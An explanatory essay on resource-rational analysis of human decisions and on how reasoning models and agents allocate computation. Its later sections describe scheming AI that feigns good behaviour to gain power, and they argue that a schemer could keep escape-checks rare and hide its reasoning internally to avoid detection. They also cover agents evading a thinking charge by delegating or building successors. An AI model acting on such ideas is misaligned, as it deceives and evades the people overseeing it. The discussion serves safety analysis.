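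Players can't know in advance what a search will reveal, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit, which treats the result of the deep search as uncertain. It predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Even when the deep search confirmed the obvious move, players thought longer if the expected benefit was high, as the theory predicts. One weakness is that the researchers used the deep search to set the amount of uncertainty, and so assumed that players know how far to trust their first impressions.

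Russek and colleagues measured how a player's chance of winning falls as the clock runs down, so they did not have to assume how much a player loses by thinking longer. A policy that weighs the benefits of thinking against this loss spends more time in longer games, and so do people. The policy also speeds up steadily as the clock runs down. People sped up less and were slowest midway through their time, perhaps because they had prepared their opening moves.

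A player who thinks longer when thinking helps more could still spend far too long on every move. In *A Check for Rational Inattention*, Howard (2024) looked for this error in millions of online moves. He compared the gain from thinking slightly longer about the current move with the loss from having less time for later ones. The two are equal if a player divides her time perfectly, because otherwise she could win more often by shifting time between the current move and later ones. Howard found that they were equal for highly skilled players. For weaker players the loss was larger, so they spent too long on their moves. Players also departed further from the ideal when they had less time.

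Laboratory experiments have found a similar excess. In a typical task, people repeatedly judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and try to earn as many points per second as possible. The best policy is to add up the evidence for each side and answer when the difference reaches a threshold, which researchers can calculate. According to Lieder and Griffiths, Holmes and Cohen compared people's performance with this policy in 2014 and found that people gather too much evidence before answering. Research on judgement commonly concludes the opposite, that people think too little.

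*Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions*, by Neuroscience News, describes a study of professional chess tournaments. Among equally difficult positions, the moves that took longer were worse on average. This is weaker evidence of overthinking than the headline suggests, because the same pattern could appear even if players always stopped thinking at the best time. A player who sees a good move at once has no reason to keep thinking, while one who is confused keeps looking.

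### Is resource rationality a method or a claim?

The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev objects that resource-rational analysis starts as a research method but turns into the claim that people really are resource-rational. He compares thinking to running: nobody sprints for 1,000 metres, which shows that runners adapt to their limits, but not that anyone jogs at the ideal pace. In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths agree that the method's successes show only that it is useful, and that people "are not perfectly resource rational". The original article was less careful, calling people's ways of deciding "surprisingly resource-rational". The case that people are resource-rational therefore depends on experiments that compare them with an independently calculated optimum, such as the planning game and Howard's chess study. People come close to the optimum under some conditions and deviate from it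 in consistent ways under others.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus argue that limited computing power does not explain many human errors. Their examples include drunk driving, fatal selfies and parachutists who forgot to pull their ripcords. They also note that most people can recognise hundreds of old schoolmates but can't remember a ten-digit passport number, although memory tricks that anyone can learn show that the brain is capable of it. Lieder and Griffiths reply that a good procedure is best on average over all the situations a person might meet, so individual disasters do not show that a procedure is bad. They add that human memory may suit the environments in which it evolved, where faces mattered and long numbers did not. The point about averages is sound, but the appeal to past environments is harder to accept because nobody can measure those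 environments well enough to say which errors they rule out.

The most serious worry about the method is that this flexibility lets a researcher adjust the assumed costs until any behaviour looks optimal. Studies have found that people decide after one or two samples and that they gather too much evidence, and both findings could count as optimal given suitable costs. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs note that resource-rational models assume limits on time in one field, on memory in another and on communication in a third, and warn of "just-so" theorising. They would rather use a single limit everywhere, the amount of information a mental process can carry. Lieder and Griffiths answer that the mind has several kinds of limit, and that researchers must support each assumed limit with evidence or test it.

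Some of the evidence meets that demand. The chess studies measured the cost of time from the results of games. A computer search for the best way to choose between bets also produced a heuristic that psychologists had not described. A person using it looks only at what each bet pays in the most likely outcome, and takes the first bet whose payoff is high enough. Lieder and Griffiths report that people in a follow-up experiment used this heuristic in just the kind of problem for which it is optimal. A researcher can't make this kind of prediction by adjusting costs after seeing the data.

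Researchers can also test the theory without knowing how burdensome people find thinking. If help with a task raises a person's chance of a correct answer from 60% to 80%, and the reward for a correct answer goes up by a dollar, the help should become worth about 20 cents more to her, however tiring she finds the task, provided that she chooses her effort optimally. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, varied the reward for accuracy and asked people how much they would pay to make the task easier. People offered more as the reward rose, but in every experiment the increase was too small. Experience and feedback did not reliably remove the error, which counts against the idea that people learn to choose their effort optimally. The result is stronger evidence against optimal thinking than a list of everyday mistakes, because different assumptions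 about how burdensome thinking is cannot explain it.

Finding the best heuristic may also be intractable for a person, for learning and for evolution, just as solving the metalevel problem exactly is for a machine. Lieder and Griffiths accept this, and expect people to use heuristics for choosing heuristics. In their 2017 theory of strategy choice, people learn to predict from a problem's features how well each strategy will work and how much time and effort it will take, and then use the most promising one. They cite this work as evidence that people come closer to resource rationality as they gain experience of a new environment. In the planning game, which has more than four billion possible patterns of revealed rewards, people can find good policies within minutes, but it is still unclear how they do it.

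### Inferring what people want

Griffiths also wants models of this kind because machines that help people must often infer their preferences from their choices, and will make mistakes if they treat every choice as the result of unlimited thought. Suppose that a shopper prefers brand A, but decides each time on a single mental sample that favours A with probability 0.7. Over ten visits she might buy A seven times and B three times. A machine that assumed perfect choices could explain this only by changes in her tastes. If it instead used a correct model of how she decides, and started with equal probabilities for the two possible preferences, it would assign a probability of about 97% to her preferring A.

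The machine needs an accurate model of people's limits for this, including how they fall short of resource rationality. Howard's weaker chess players spend too long on their moves. A machine that assumed they were using their clocks well would infer from the wasted minutes that they did not much mind losing on time.

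## What does the theory imply about AI agents and their capabilities?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The metalevel problem applies to it because every further step takes time and money. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic let users choose a level of effort, but within that level the length of the reasoning depends on what the model learned in training.

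In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), De Sabbata and colleagues tried to train models to reason more efficiently. They scored each piece of reasoning by how much it raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer, minus a penalty that grew with its length. They then trained the model on its own highest-scoring reasoning. This reduced the number of tokens (word fragments) it generated by 20 to 37% compared with standard reasoning methods, with about the same accuracy.

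### How reasoning models spend a budget

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a harder test, in which several questions shared one token budget. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Five of the models were open-weight, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and two were versions of the larger DeepSeek-V4. The exams showed how many points each question was worth, and the models could answer in any order. A sensible student would start with the questions that offer the most points for the least work, and abandon any they were not making progress on.

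The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and wrote less on the later ones. The points on offer hardly affected how much they wrote. In the 20-question exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions. Telling them to plan first raised this to 54%, but they did not put more effort into the questions worth more points. In one set of ten-question exams, about a third of all tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even when it could use up to 40,960 tokens on that question alone.

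Fan and colleagues also had the models answer each question separately with an equal share of the budget. In five-question exams, the models scored 2.6 points higher on average when they divided the budget themselves. In 20-question exams, they scored 5 points lower, and all seven models did worse. Bad allocation may not explain the whole loss, because answering questions separately also prevents them from interfering with one another.

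The metalevel problem also includes deciding when to give up. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared six open-weight reasoning models with people on three kinds of puzzle. In the main one, the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The models tended to write more on the puzzles that took people longer. But when people attempted the same puzzle, successful attempts typically lasted about 27% longer than failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones.

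Wang interprets this using the value of computation, which depends on the prospect of progress as well as difficulty. People may give up when they no longer expect progress, while models keep going. The data do not show that the models' extra reasoning was wasted, because a search can be worth making even if it fails. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models, and weaker models may simply write more. Wang proposes randomly giving the same model different reasoning budgets to measure what further reasoning adds.

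### When more thinking makes answers worse

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) interrupted models after each line of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. Most of the questions involved images. If the models had stopped at their first correct answer, their accuracy would have been nearly 10% higher on average, and up to 21% higher. No real system could follow this rule, because it requires knowing the correct answer. The rule also gives credit for lucky guesses, but luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Models lost a correct answer more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier.

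*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) found much smaller losses in written mathematics. The researchers took 379 points at which a small model already had the right answer and ran four new continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and in 348 of the 379 cases the model never lost the answer. Even a perfect stopping rule would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for a larger one, but it would have saved 39% of the tokens. They checked for an answer only every 512 tokens, so they would have missed correct answers that appeared briefly. This may explain part of the difference from Caldarella and colleagues' results.

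Zhou and colleagues also explain why accuracy often appears to fall as reasoning gets longer. Models finish the easy problems first, so the problems still running are the hard ones. When the researchers followed the same attempts over time, the answers generally stayed as good or improved. They write the value of continuing as

probability that the final answer is right − probability that the current answer is right − cost

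This quantity comes from the theory of optimal stopping, but it is in effect the net value of computation. If a model has a 50% chance of finishing with the right answer, it should stop if its current answer has a 75% chance of being right, and may gain by continuing if that chance is 25%. A forecast of the final result alone is therefore not enough to decide when to stop.

Extra computation can do more harm in agents that act over many steps. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) let three small language models try out possible actions before choosing one. In Plancraft, a crafting task based on the game Minecraft, one model succeeded 29.8% of the time without trying out actions first and 16.3% of the time with a fixed amount of this extra computation.

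Many systems run extra computation when the model is uncertain, but Li and colleagues found that in a fact-checking task, greater uncertainty predicted more benefit from extra computation for one model and less for another. A model may be uncertain because it has several good options, which simulation can help it compare, or because it lacks information that simulation can't supply. The researchers therefore trained a rule for when to run extra computation, using its measured benefit in each setting. In 16 of 18 settings, this rule had the highest success rate of the seven they compared. In Plancraft, however, one model's success rate fell from 29.8% without extra computation to 23.3% with the rule.

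The classical theory guarantees that the gross value of computation is never negative, provided the agent has coherent beliefs and uses the result correctly. Li and colleagues say that the theory assumes the value of computation is never negative, and that this assumption fails when the same model both proposes and evaluates actions. Their experiments measure the gain an agent actually gets, while the theorem concerns the gain it should expect by its own probabilities. A model that tends to abandon right answers for wrong ones also breaks at least one of the theorem's conditions, since a coherent agent would keep its earlier answer unless later reasoning gave it good grounds to switch. This may be difficult for a language model because a misleading step stays in its context and affects everything it writes afterwards. The experiments therefore don't refute the theorem, but designers can't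 rely on it for these systems.

### Getting more from the same model

If a model allocates its computation badly, a better allocation rule should improve its results without any change to the model. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) describe overthinking as a failure of resource-rational metareasoning. They trained a small second model to prevent it. After each paragraph of the first model's reasoning, this controller lets it continue, tells it to be brief or skip ahead, or makes it conclude. The training reward favoured correct answers and, among those, shorter reasoning. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy rose by 4.7 points and the output fell by 53.3%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the output fell by 45.6% over four benchmarks but accuracy did not improve. These savings do not account for the controller's own computation.

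In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) built a controller for agents that make hundreds of calls to a model. In each cycle, the controller updates a short summary of progress, proposes further work, judges which proposal is worth the computation given the remaining budget, and sends instructions to "workers" that carry it out. The researchers compared it with a simpler agent that had the same workers but chose each step in a single call, after reading the whole history. Both agents could use up to 100 calls per problem, or 1,200 in a task called ProgramBench, where the agent must rebuild a program it can run but whose code it can't see. The table shows scores in per cent, first for the simpler agent and then with the controller.

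| Model | Mathematical proofs | Grid puzzles | Long reasoning problems | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 → 91.3 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 53.5 → 62.7 | 46.9 → 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 63.7 → 71.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 | 65.3 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The agent with the controller did better in all twelve comparisons, though some differences are small enough to be chance. It also used more computation in some cases. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, the simpler agent stopped after about 18% of its allowed calls, while the agent with the controller used roughly five times as many. More calls alone might not have helped the simpler agent much, since with Opus 4.8 it doubled its calls as its allowance grew and gained only 2.6 points. The controller's own calls are also a burden when the budget is small. With 400 calls, Opus 4.8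 scored 56.6% with the controller and 62.7% without it. The controller judges the value of each option in words rather than calculating it, so the results support explicit metareasoning in general more than they support Russell and Wefald's formula.

Dahal and colleagues conclude that the ability to direct a long run is a part of an agent's capability that researchers can measure and improve separately. A test score therefore describes a model together with a budget and a way of using that budget. In the simpler agent, GPT-5.5 scored about 64% at every budget, so someone who tested only that agent might have concluded that more computation was useless. With the controller, the score rose from 64.1% to 71.5% as the budget grew from 400 calls to 1,200.

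A better model can greatly improve an AI agent even when the method of allocating computation stays the same, so poor allocation does not set a ceiling on what agents can do. On ProgramBench, the simpler agent scored 46.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 65.3% with Opus 4.8, a difference twice as large as any gain from the controller. Better allocation could add to the improvement from a better model.

### Will advanced agents maximise expected utility?

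In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems will tend to act as expected-utility maximisers, because agents with inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, an agent that would pay to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A can pay three times and end up where it started. The philosopher Adam Bales replied in 2023 that this argument from exploitation fails, though he thinks its failure can teach us something about how to model advanced AI.

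One can infer a further objection from bounded optimality. Keeping choices consistent takes computation, so the best program for a given machine may leave some inconsistencies in place. Suppose a purchasing program chooses the cheaper of two suppliers if their prices differ by more than $10, and otherwise the one with higher quality. Supplier A charges $100, B charges $108 and C charges $116, and quality rises with price. The program prefers B to A and C to B, but it also prefers A to C. If this inconsistency loses 50 cents per order on average, and a fuller comparison would cost $2 in computing, the inconsistent program is better.

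Agents still face pressure to be consistent when inconsistency costs more than the computation needed to remove it. If a rival discovered the cycle and charged the program for each swap, the losses could soon exceed $2 per order, and the best program would then include the fuller comparison. The best program might also include it if computing became cheaper. An advanced agent might therefore be consistent in large or frequent decisions and inconsistent in small ones.

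A defender of Omohundro could correctly answer that a bounded-optimal program, taken as a whole, maximises expected utility once the utility lost to computing is included. But this does not let an observer predict the agent's individual choices from its preferences over outcomes, and the claim that advanced agents will be maximisers is mainly used to make such predictions.

### Can an agent afford hidden aims?

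In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers models that behave well in training only to gain power later. Such a model has to work out that good behaviour serves its aims, and keep checking whether it could now escape human control. If it also sabotages its work, it has to hide that. This reasoning uses resources that could have gone into the task, so training might favour models without hidden aims.

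Carlsmith estimates the size of this effect for a model that runs at most 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, it uses up about 0.1% of the model's computation. Hidden aims could be simpler to represent than the aims the developers intended, but he thinks this would save at most 0.0001% of the model's parameters. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably matters more than the simplicity. But he thinks both effects could easily be "in the noise" compared with factors such as when the developers stop training, and he does not consider the argument very strong.

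The theory suggests that a capable schemer could keep its extra reasoning small. Checking for a chance to escape is worthwhile only if the result might change what the model does, so a model that chose its computations well would check rarely, when something suggested a real opportunity. Carlsmith makes this argument in terms of speed, and its connection with metareasoning is an inference. He expects the checks to be more demanding if people monitor the model closely and set traps for it. Length penalties like De Sabbata's and Wen's could also discourage reasoning that does not improve the answer, but they apply only to written reasoning. A model might avoid them by doing the same reasoning internally, where people would find it harder to detect.

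### Would charging for thought make an agent less extreme?

An agent that searches very hard for the best plan may find one that exploits a mistake in the goal its designers gave it. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes reducing this danger by making the agent pay for its own thinking. The post itself draws on the metareasoning literature, and illustrates the idea with a machine that sells tickets. Each ticket carries a random number between 0 and 1, and the player can cash in only her best one. If her best ticket is worth u, another ticket improves it by (1 − u)²/2 on average. If a ticket costs c, she should therefore stop once

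u > 1 − √(2c)

If each ticket costs 0.02, she should accept anything above 0.8, and will need five tickets on average. If each costs 0.0002, she should wait for something above 0.98, which takes about fifty tickets on average. If buying a ticket stands for considering a plan, a larger penalty for thinking makes the agent settle sooner for a plan that is merely good. The agent is still maximising expected utility, because its utility includes the penalty.

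One objection is that the agent could avoid the charge by delegating its thinking to another system or by building a successor that is not subject to it. The post replies that the charge also limits the search for such escapes, so the agent may settle on an ordinary plan before it finds one. The post acknowledges that this protection weakens over time. An agent with a 1% chance of finding an escape at each decision has a 63% chance of finding one within 100 decisions, and once it escapes, the charge no longer gives it a reason to search less.

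The charge also limits only how many plans the agent considers, not how extreme they are. In the ticket example, every plan is a random draw, but a capable agent would probably think of highly effective plans first. If its first idea exploits a mistake in its goal, the charge gives it a reason to stop looking and act on that idea.
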